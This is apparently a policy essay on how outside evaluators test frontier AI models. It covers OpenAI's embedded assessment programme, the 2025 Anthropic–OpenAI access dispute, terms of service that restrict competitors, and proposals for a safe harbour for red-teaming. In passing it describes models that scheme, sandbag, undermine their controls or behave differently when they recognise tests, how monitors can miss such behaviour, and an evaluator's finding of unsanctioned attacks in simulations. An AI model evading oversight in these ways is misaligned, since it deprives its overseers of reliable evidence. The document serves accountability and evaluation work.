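The paper recommends two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal activations and train the model further. This lets them search for harmful prompts much more efficiently and check whether a little extra training brings back a behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack depended mainly on outside-the-box access, because it was studying records of a past event.

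One reply is that deep access costs too much. A statistical comparison of two sets of API replies can cost less than a dollar, while Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI commits 24 person-months of work. Some tests also need more computing power than an evaluator has. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI trained the model further to be as dangerous as possible, and asked outside assessors to review the method instead of repeating the work. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Such reviewers can find flaws in an experiment, but they have to rely on the developer for its results.

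Security is a more serious objection. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model creates another way for someone to steal it, and OpenAI says that sensitive access requires strict security measures. Casper and colleagues anticipated this and proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work in a secure environment without taking the weights away. OpenAI's 2026 programme takes a similar approach, with assessors working on site. Security is therefore a better reason to control access than to refuse it.

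Behaviour alone can show a good deal, since one genuine transcript proves that a behaviour can happen. Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee an answer. The version of Anthropic's auditing agent that could examine a model's internals still failed to solve its puzzle most of the time.

Evaluators most clearly need deep access to support claims about causes, events before release, and behaviour that a model never shows. Claims about unseen behaviour are even harder to support when the model can recognise tests. As Apollo Research has argued, a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless in every evaluation and act differently once deployed, and more conversations of the same kind would not expose it.

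### What outside assessors could see before the embedded programme

Developers were already giving selected outsiders more than API access. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, assessors in cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several other groups got the raw reasoning text. OpenAI said the reasoning text helped those groups identify scheming or deliberate underperformance that might not be visible in the answers.

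In return for access, assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 treat both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Under such a contract, an assessor would need permission even to describe the limits on its work.

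METR negotiated a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. Because METR assessed companies instead of particular releases, it could examine models that had no release date.

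### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

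The four agreements differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, reasoning traces, rewards, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
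| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, according to OpenAI |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
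| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems, in ways not yet spelled out | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's task is the most ambitious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo's team of six will examine over four months: training did not incentivise subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion here means a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them.

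The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and describe the conditions it worked under. It can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

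Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in similar detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, and it may not publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that another model like GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than any model on sale, it would report this to the committee but could not publish it.

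Goodfire seems to be helping OpenAI more than auditing it, and Mowshowitz compares its work to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well make the models safer, but a reader who wants an independent judgement of OpenAI will get more from the other three.

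### The dispute over what Apollo was promised

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

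OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI scaled back METR's role, acknowledging in a footnote to its announcement that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

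The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment to mean one part of a model's training, which others identified as the reinforcement learning stage. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said the evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

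Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is. The claim that training did not incentivise subversion covers all of training. The largest run is a sensible place to begin, but a clean result from one stage cannot support the whole claim. In a memo, Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also raised this possibility.

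The claim about internal use is similarly hard to check, even with generous access. Suppose OpenAI's staff have had a million working sessions with a model, and it attempted subversion in 20 of them. An evaluator who reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random has an 18% chance of finding even one. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to read about 139,000. In practice, evaluators will start from the sessions that OpenAI's monitors flagged, which is far more efficient but will miss whatever the monitors missed. METR therefore has good reason to test the monitors separately, as OpenAI has preliminarily agreed.

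### Anthropic's commitment

Altman's promise was a response to Anthropic. On 12 September Dario Amodei, its chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for embedded outside evaluators across the industry. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for other companies, and Mowshowitz describes this as a pledge of employee-level access.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR counts it among the work outside evaluators had already done, and says it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself. A competitor with a Claude account could not have done this assessment, because prompting Claude cannot measure how Anthropic works. Amodei later published a second part of his essay. According to Mowshowitz, he set out in it what AI legislation should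 include and the steps Anthropic had taken towards it on its own.

None of this shows what Anthropic's embedded evaluators may read, whom they may talk to or what they may publish. Apollo's and Transluce's terms are public, and critics used them to show that OpenAI had fallen short of its promise. We would need the same detail from Anthropic to compare the two companies fairly.

### Why competitors do not get the same access

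An embedded evaluator needs the same records that a competitor would most like to have. Reward data and training code show how a company improves its models. Raw reasoning text is useful for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI withheld this text from Anthropic even though both had agreed to the tests. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold intellectual property even from Apollo, which does not sell a competing model, so OpenAI is unlikely to be more open with a company that does.

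Conflicts of interest are a separate obstacle. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts, and its protocols include disclosures and cooling-off periods. An Anthropic employee would be very unlikely to pass this screening. Even if one did, readers would have reason to discount a damaging report on a competitor, and a positive one might look like an exchange of favours.

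Excluding rivals rules out some of the few organisations equipped to test these models. OpenAI chose a review of its gpt-oss experiments over independent experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. A 2026 agreement under which rivals would test each other's models remains unsigned.

Rivals could still contribute indirectly if an embedded evaluator ran their published tests on an unreleased checkpoint, without the rivals seeing the model. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models it is shown, and Anthropic's Petri is already public. A rival could not adjust its test as the results came in, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams relied on doing in 2025, but OpenAI would not have to show its training methods to a competitor.

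### What evaluators still need from the developer

An embedded evaluator needs the developer's agreement at almost every step, from the choice of models and dates to the computers and desks, while someone testing through an API needs only an account. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what is investigated. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the published terms support its point about OpenAI's control.

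Evaluators who ask for a checkpoint from the middle of training also have to trust the developer's label, just as customers do when they request a dated model name. Someone with access to the training code and infrastructure could check how and when the checkpoint was made. This is one practical use for the employee-like access that METR asked for in October.

The terms give evaluators some leverage. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees the company. Transluce can also ask for more access during the six weeks, though OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

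## Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI and the terms that bar competitors

Testing a rival's model through a public API also depends on the developer, which writes the terms of service and can close the tester's account. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on Tuesday 29 July 2025, a few weeks after the two companies had finished testing each other's models. WIRED broke the story that Friday, citing unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following week.

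| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic cuts most of its direct supply of Claude to the coding tool Windsurf |
| June to early July | Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models |
| 16 July | Windsurf's paying users have direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 29 July | Anthropic revokes OpenAI's API access |
| 1 August | WIRED reports the cutoff |
| Early August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
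| 27 August | Both companies publish the results of their joint tests |

### Windsurf and the idea of selling Claude to OpenAI

Windsurf lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In early June, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold to Windsurf for three older Claude models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and was willing to keep paying, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf issued before the software company Cognition acquired it. Free users then needed their own API key to use those models.

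Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he told a conference, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, the rest of the company merged with Cognition, and by 16 July all paying Windsurf users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. That timing fits Kaplan's main explanation, although extra computing capacity could also account for it.

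In the same month as Kaplan's remark, Anthropic was taking part in joint tests for which OpenAI used Claude through the API. Anthropic was evidently willing to let a competitor test Claude but not build on it. The July dispute was about whether OpenAI had been testing Claude or building on it.

### Two accounts of what OpenAI did with Claude

Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, before GPT-5's launch. He called this a direct violation of the terms of service.

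WIRED's sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systems and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and safety-sensitive prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, said it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called the cutoff disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

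These accounts can both be true. A company of OpenAI's size could easily have been using Claude Code to write parts of its products while also sending the same prompts to Claude and GPT-5 to compare the models. The press often conflated the two uses. Crouse (2025) wrote in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code to test GPT-5, while Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* found it unclear what OpenAI had been using Claude for. Anthropic's server logs would probably show how OpenAI used Claude, but outsiders can't see them.

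It would also help to know what kind of account the programmers used. Anthropic's commercial terms cover Claude Code used through the API or a business plan, and its consumer terms cover use on a personal subscription. Both restrict building competing products, but closing a company's API account would not by itself stop an employee from using Claude Code on a personal subscription.

OpenAI had chosen not to cut Anthropic off, but its own contract would have let it object to similar conduct, which weakens Wong's point about OpenAI's API staying open. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop competing models, so an Anthropic engineer who asked an OpenAI model to write training code for Claude would have broken that rule. A year later, OpenAI moved to end the access of Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought it.

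### Whether OpenAI kept its access for safety tests

Anthropic said it would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to Tom's Guide, and agreed with OpenAI that such access was standard industry practice. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify for this kind of access. Anthropic could have meant that a safety team would keep its old account, have to apply for a new one, or need Anthropic's approval for each test.

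There is little evidence that Anthropic kept the promise. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the cutoff unrelated to the tests when the joint results came out, and that the team that had lost access was a separate one. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic who worked on its half of the exercise, said four weeks after the cutoff that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude in future. He might have said this even if their access had never stopped, but he did not confirm that they had access at the time.

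The joint reports don't show whether OpenAI could still test Claude after the cutoff, because both companies had finished testing by early July. They do show that the researchers kept cooperating. Bowman and colleagues exchanged results with OpenAI before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings, and OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers in its report. That cooperation didn't require an account with the other company, though, as a new round of tests would. OpenAI's report includes no test of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August.

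### What Anthropic's terms forbid

The clause that Anthropic invoked, which has three parts, already appeared in a copy of its commercial terms from April 2024. The version of the terms in force at the time of the cutoff took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

Under part (a), a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including by training a competing AI model, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Part (b) bars customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the services, and part (c) bars them from helping anyone else do these things. Part (a) in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* also covers reselling the services, which Anthropic's archived terms did not mention at that point.

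Part (a) depends on why the customer is using Claude. Sending Claude 500 test prompts and publishing the results is not building a product, so on an ordinary reading the clause does not forbid publishing cross-lab findings. But the clause also covers far more than training, because a competing "product or service" need not be a model. An engineer who has Claude write a billing page for ChatGPT is arguably using Claude to build a competing product, even though no model is trained on the output.

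Part (c) matters to outside evaluators because they may support a competitor's breach without building anything themselves. This could happen if a contractor tests Claude and gives the full transcripts to OpenAI, which then trains a model on them. An evaluator that works for several developers therefore has good reason to keep each one's transcripts separate.

The exception for approved uses applies only to part (a), and in practice rivals get permission through it. The 2025 exercise took place by agreement, so Anthropic would have had little basis for calling OpenAI's tests a breach. A competitor that tests Claude without asking has to rely on its own reading of "build".

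The clause also applies to customers who buy Claude from another company. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, contain the same restriction. Anthropic's terms for schools contain it too, which suggests that Anthropic uses it as standard wording and did not draft it with OpenAI in mind.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the commercial terms, include no exception for rivals' safety tests. They do include one for fine-tuning, which is further training of a Claude model on a customer's own examples. Without that exception, a customer who paid Anthropic to adapt Claude might technically break the ban on training. Anthropic could add a similar exception for safety testing, so that testers would not have to guess what "build" covers.

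The same document allows Anthropic to designate some models as "Covered Models", for which it may retain a customer's prompts and replies and review them for safety, even if it had promised the customer not to store them. A competitor that sends unpublished test scenarios to such a model gives Anthropic's reviewers a chance to read them. A tester who wants to reuse a scenario on the next Claude model can therefore no longer be sure that Anthropic hasn't seen it, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic would train on it.

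### What OpenAI, Google and xAI forbid

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using the model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". An older version of OpenAI's terms allowed, for example, models mainly intended to classify or organise data. That wording might have let a tester train a small classifier to recognise harmful replies, but it is not an exception for safety tests.

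OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers only competing models, not other products. It may be broader in one respect, since it doesn't require that the customer intended to compete when sending the prompts. If a tester collects replies for a safety report and a colleague uses them a year later to train a rival model, the later use breaks the agreement.

Other restrictions in the same list are at least as awkward for safety testers. Customers may not bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. They also may not circumvent rate limits or extract data except as the service permits. OpenAI's separate business terms also prohibit model extraction (reconstructing a model or part of it from its replies) and any other attempt to discover the service's underlying components. Testing whether an API adds a hidden system prompt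 may count as such an attempt.

OpenAI's agreement could also restrict how competitors publish their results. It gives customers ownership of the output, which should let them print transcripts. But neither party may put the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission, or make public statements about their relationship. The clause, headed "No Publicity", is presumably aimed at customers who advertise their suppliers. Read literally, it would let OpenAI object to a competitor's web page that names OpenAI above a chart of its models' failures.

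The table gives a literal reading of both companies' terms. Either company could be more lenient in practice.

| What a competitor does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a comparison of refusal rates | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, though naming OpenAI may need permission |
| Tries jailbreaks | Needs authorisation under its usage policy | Forbidden without OpenAI's agreement |
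| Uses the results to decide what to fix in its own model | Arguably forbidden | Arguably forbidden |
| Trains its own model on the replies | Forbidden unless approved | Forbidden outside the listed exceptions |
| Has the model write code for a rival product that is not an AI model | Forbidden unless approved | Outside the competitor clause |

Google's terms for the Gemini API, like OpenAI's, focus on competing models. The business terms of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, go further than the others by prohibiting the use of its services to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with" them. A safety test that improves a rival chatbot would easily fall under that ban.

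### What happens to a customer who breaks the terms

OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice first and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem, but it can suspend access without notice where necessary. It can end the contract only if the customer commits a serious breach and does not fix it within 30 days of a written warning.

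The financial risk is modest for most testers. OpenAI's agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer that breaks the restrictions loses this protection. Even then, its total liability cannot exceed what it paid OpenAI over the previous 12 months, unless the breach amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A rival that spent $50,000 on tests in that period and broke a rule by accident would owe at most $50,000, but it could owe much more if it knowingly ignored the rule.

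Disputes go to binding arbitration, which is usually private. Courts are therefore unlikely to clarify what it means for a model to "compete", or whether reading a rival's answers counts as using them to develop a model.

Losing access is the more likely penalty, and the broad terms give the owner a lot of discretion over it. Because ordinary safety testing involves jailbreaks, a developer that dislikes a competitor's findings can usually cite a broken rule without mentioning the findings. There is no evidence that Anthropic acted for this reason in July 2025, and its August report pointed readers to OpenAI's findings on Claude, which OpenAI published the same day. But a tester who expects to need the account next year has a reason to be gentle, and readers of a cross-lab finding cannot tell whether the tester held back.

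### Distillation as the motive

Developers have a good reason to restrict how competitors use their models' replies, because distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, costs far less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Distillation is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, for instance to make a smaller and cheaper version.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic argued that distillation, besides causing commercial loss, might produce models with dangerous abilities but without the original's safeguards.

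These accusations are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, based on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. The clause was already in Anthropic's terms by April 2024, almost two years before the accusations. It gives Anthropic clear grounds for closing accounts, but it will not deter a company prepared to open thousands of them under false names. The companies most likely to obey it are those with reputations to protect and lawyers, such as OpenAI and Google, which are also the best equipped to run serious safety tests.

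The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's earlier decision in 2025 might be meant to stop Claude's output from reaching OpenAI through Windsurf, and that the later cutoff that year looked designed to keep Claude data out of competing models. That is plausible, but neither Nulty nor Kaplan accused OpenAI of distillation. The clause also covers using a coding tool to write software, which is a different activity from distillation.

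### One set of prompts, several uses

Rival testers face a difficulty because the same replies can be used both in a safety report and to develop a product. Suppose OpenAI sends Claude and an unfinished GPT model the same 500 prompts, in which simulated users mention self-harm. A judge model scores all 1,000 replies and rates Claude's higher in 60 cases.

OpenAI can now publish the comparison, and few people would object. It can also tell the team training the GPT model that the model's answers are weak when users mention self-harm indirectly. Most people would want a safety team to do this, but it uses access to Claude to improve a competing product. OpenAI could also add Claude's 60 better replies to the training data, but that is small-scale distillation, which both companies' terms forbid.

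The 500 prompts are the same for any of these uses. Anthropic sees the requests and replies, but whether OpenAI has broken the terms depends entirely on what OpenAI does afterwards on its own computers.

Volume is also a poor way to tell a safety test from one of these campaigns. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's main auditor held conversations that drew about 26,000 replies from the tested model. If it did this for each of OpenAI's four models, it collected about 104,000 replies. Anthropic put the DeepSeek campaign at just over 150,000 exchanges. A volume limit would catch the other two campaigns, which ran to millions of exchanges, but it could not separate DeepSeek's from a thorough safety test.

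The content of the requests can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would make Claude a source of rewards for training another model. But safety testers also routinely ask models to grade answers, and a tester using Claude to judge GPT models' answers would send requests that look much the same.

Even the 2025 exercise, which both companies had approved, contributed to model development. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about Claude's limitations from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped them improve their own tools. OpenAI used the exercise to re-examine some of its internal tests. Such tools and tests help shape later models. If any benefit to the tester's own products counted as a breach, no useful cross-lab test could comply with the terms.

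One answer is to separate safety staff from the rest of the company. Zaremba's explanation depended on such a separation, since the team that lost access was not the team that had run the safety tests. A company could let only its safety staff use the rival's API and forbid them to pass anything on. But a safety team exists partly to change the company's products, and it couldn't do that if it were forbidden to share its findings.

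A better place for the barrier is between findings and transcripts. In the self-harm example, OpenAI's safety team could tell the training team that the GPT model did worse on indirect mentions and describe the fault in its own words, but keep Claude's replies to itself. The training team would then have to write better answers without copying Claude's, which would remove most of the distillation risk. Anthropic's clause might still prohibit the practice, because the finding would help to build a competing model, so Anthropic would need to approve it or change the wording.

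Anthropic could check such a promise only if OpenAI cooperated. An outside auditor could hold the transcripts and record who opened them. This would cost more than testing through an ordinary account but much less than the embedded programmes OpenAI now runs.

Claude Code is the easier case. Staff who use it to write a product's code are not testing the model, so Anthropic's objection to that use does not threaten safety research. But cutting off a whole company's API access could also block its testers, who may share an account with the programmers. Anthropic tried to address this by promising to keep access open for evaluations.

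### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Before the dispute, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms and enforcement discourage outsiders from testing models for safety. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) A researcher who gets a model to produce harmful text may lose their account or fear a lawsuit, even if they meant to report the weakness.

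Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. The legal safe harbour is a commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows responsible disclosure rules for vulnerabilities. The technical safe harbour is a commitment not to suspend accounts for such research. Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from an abuser by looking at the prompts, they suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, and giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Some companies already ran their own access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these insufficient, partly because a company that chooses who gets access can exclude critics it dislikes.

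The proposal borrows from computer security, where many companies publicly promise not to pursue researchers who find flaws and report them responsibly. It addresses the clauses against bypassing safeguards quite well, but the competitor clauses are a different problem because they concern what the tester later does with the replies. A university group that tests Claude and also trains small open models of its own might need protection from both kinds of clause.

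Whether a competitor should qualify is a harder question. Longpre and colleagues were writing about independent research in the public interest, and an AI company testing its closest rival is not independent. It can gain customers from an alarming result and choose which results to publish. A promise that covered rivals would also be easy to abuse. DeepSeek could have described its grading requests as a safety study, and Anthropic would have had to prove otherwise before closing the accounts.

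On the other side, good faith in security research depends mostly on conduct, so a company can act in good faith whatever its commercial interests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other their results before publication, described their methods and acknowledged where their own test set-ups had been unfair. Few universities could have matched the scale of their tests. Excluding rivals would also leave such tests dependent on private agreements, which either company can decline to renew.

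A workable version for competitors would probably need stricter conditions than one for academics. The rival could register the test with a neutral body, use a named account, share its results with the owner before publishing, and agree never to train on the replies, which an auditor would check. In return, the owner could not close the account over results it disliked.

Such an arrangement would not have prevented the cutoff of July 2025. Anthropic could still have ended OpenAI's use of Claude Code, since writing software is not safety research. But it would have had to keep the safety team's account open or explain to someone why it had not. Anthropic promised OpenAI much the same thing, but OpenAI had only a spokesperson's statement to rely on.

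## Contracts written for rivals: the unsigned testing agreement and the OpenAI–SpaceX deal

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding contract for testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks on 21 September. No reports of a signing seem to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI did sign a contract with another competitor that year. On 2 December, three months after giving notice that it would stop, it announced that it would keep supplying its models to a coding tool owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The contract covers supply rather than testing, but it shows what OpenAI will accept from a rival it distrusts.

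### Were OpenAI and Anthropic still talking?

Press accounts of the testing agreement disagree. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described ongoing negotiations whose details might still change, and the Indian newspaper Mint also reported that talks were under way. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the agreement had reached the contract stage before falling through. His source was a podcast, which said that "the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons".

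The original report's wording suggests that the talks were already over or had stalled. The headline uses the past tense, "neared", and the summary dates the idea to the recent past, before the cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* also dates the discussions between the companies and their lawyers to earlier in the year, although its headline describes the talks as ongoing. Other outlets may have made the same mistake.

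Most likely, lawyers worked on a contract in the first half of 2026 and the companies did not sign it. It is less certain that anyone formally dropped it, because the only source for that is an investment site's summary of a podcast.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may have added to the confusion by saying on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. That work could have included testing, but it started too late to be the talks The Information described.

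### What the contract would have changed

Under the reported terms, each company would have received API access to the models the other already sold, so it could look for vulnerabilities and dangerous behaviour. The terms excluded unreleased models and barred each company from keeping the other's data.

The main benefit of the testing agreement would have been legal certainty. A competitor working under standard terms has to guess whether its tests count as building a rival product, and it needs separate permission to attempt jailbreaks. A signed contract to look for vulnerabilities should settle both points. The agreement might also have prevented another sudden cutoff, but that depends on how much notice either side had to give, which the reports do not mention.

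| Limit on outside testing | Effect of the reported terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses against competitors | Largely removed, through written permission |
| Sudden loss of the account | Reduced, if the contract required notice |
| Filters around the model | Unknown; in 2025 the companies relaxed some by agreement |
| Raw reasoning text | Unknown |
| Changes behind a fixed model name | Unknown |
| Unreleased models | Not removed |
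| Checkpoints from training | Not removed |

The 2025 exercise also covered only released models, so the contract would have made such an exercise easier to repeat but not much deeper. For example, Anthropic could have tested GPT-6 Astra but not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What a promise to keep no data would cost

The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation, since a company that deletes the replies of its rival's model cannot train on them. But if "data" includes the replies, the promise would also weaken the tests.

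In 2025, OpenAI reread Claude's answers and found that its judge model had misclassified some polite redirections as compliance. It could not have caught the mistake if it had deleted each answer after scoring it. Testers also need saved answers to check later whether a model has changed and to prove to sceptical readers that a behaviour occurred.

Testers would benefit if "data" meant only the test prompts that one company sends to the other's servers, because the model's owner could not then store them and prepare for the next round. The accounts of the agreement don't define the word. A contract could serve both purposes by leaving the transcripts with an outside auditor, who would let the tester consult but not copy them.

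### Musk's plan, and the liability that follows a warning

In July 2026 Musk proposed that AI companies give competitors a week or two to test their models before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. At a conference in September he said that his own xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese developers should take part. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that, by his own account, the competing labs had not accepted.

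Under Musk's plan, rivals could publish any problem that the developer left unfixed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). The government would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings. He compared this to the American film industry's self-regulation and conceded that nothing could force China to take part.

A week or two is long enough to run automated tests. Anthropic's second auditor took about half an hour per run in 2025, so 50 runs on one model would take 25 hours even if they ran one after another. Interpreting the results takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI finished testing in early July that year and published on 27 August. If OpenAI had given early access only a week or two before the planned October release, testers would also have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company had shelved the model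 by then.

Ehsan quotes Musk as saying that if a company shipped a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Someone harmed by a product usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a dated warning from an expert competitor is good evidence that it knew of the danger. The company therefore has a financial reason to fix the fault, which gives the test some force.

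It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to refuse the test. Ehsan argues that voluntary testing is unstable because the first company to join creates a written record of known risks that companies staying out avoid, so only a rule for everyone would work. This is reasonable, but there is no evidence that this concern ended the talks between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The liability problem is also smaller for the contract those two companies discussed. It covered models already on sale, so after a warning the owner would have had to decide whether to keep selling them, and could often have responded by tightening a filter. Developers already release models after outside warnings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its system card included UK AISI's early finding of unsanctioned attacks in simulations. A warning from a rival would differ mainly because the rival has a commercial interest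 in publicising it.

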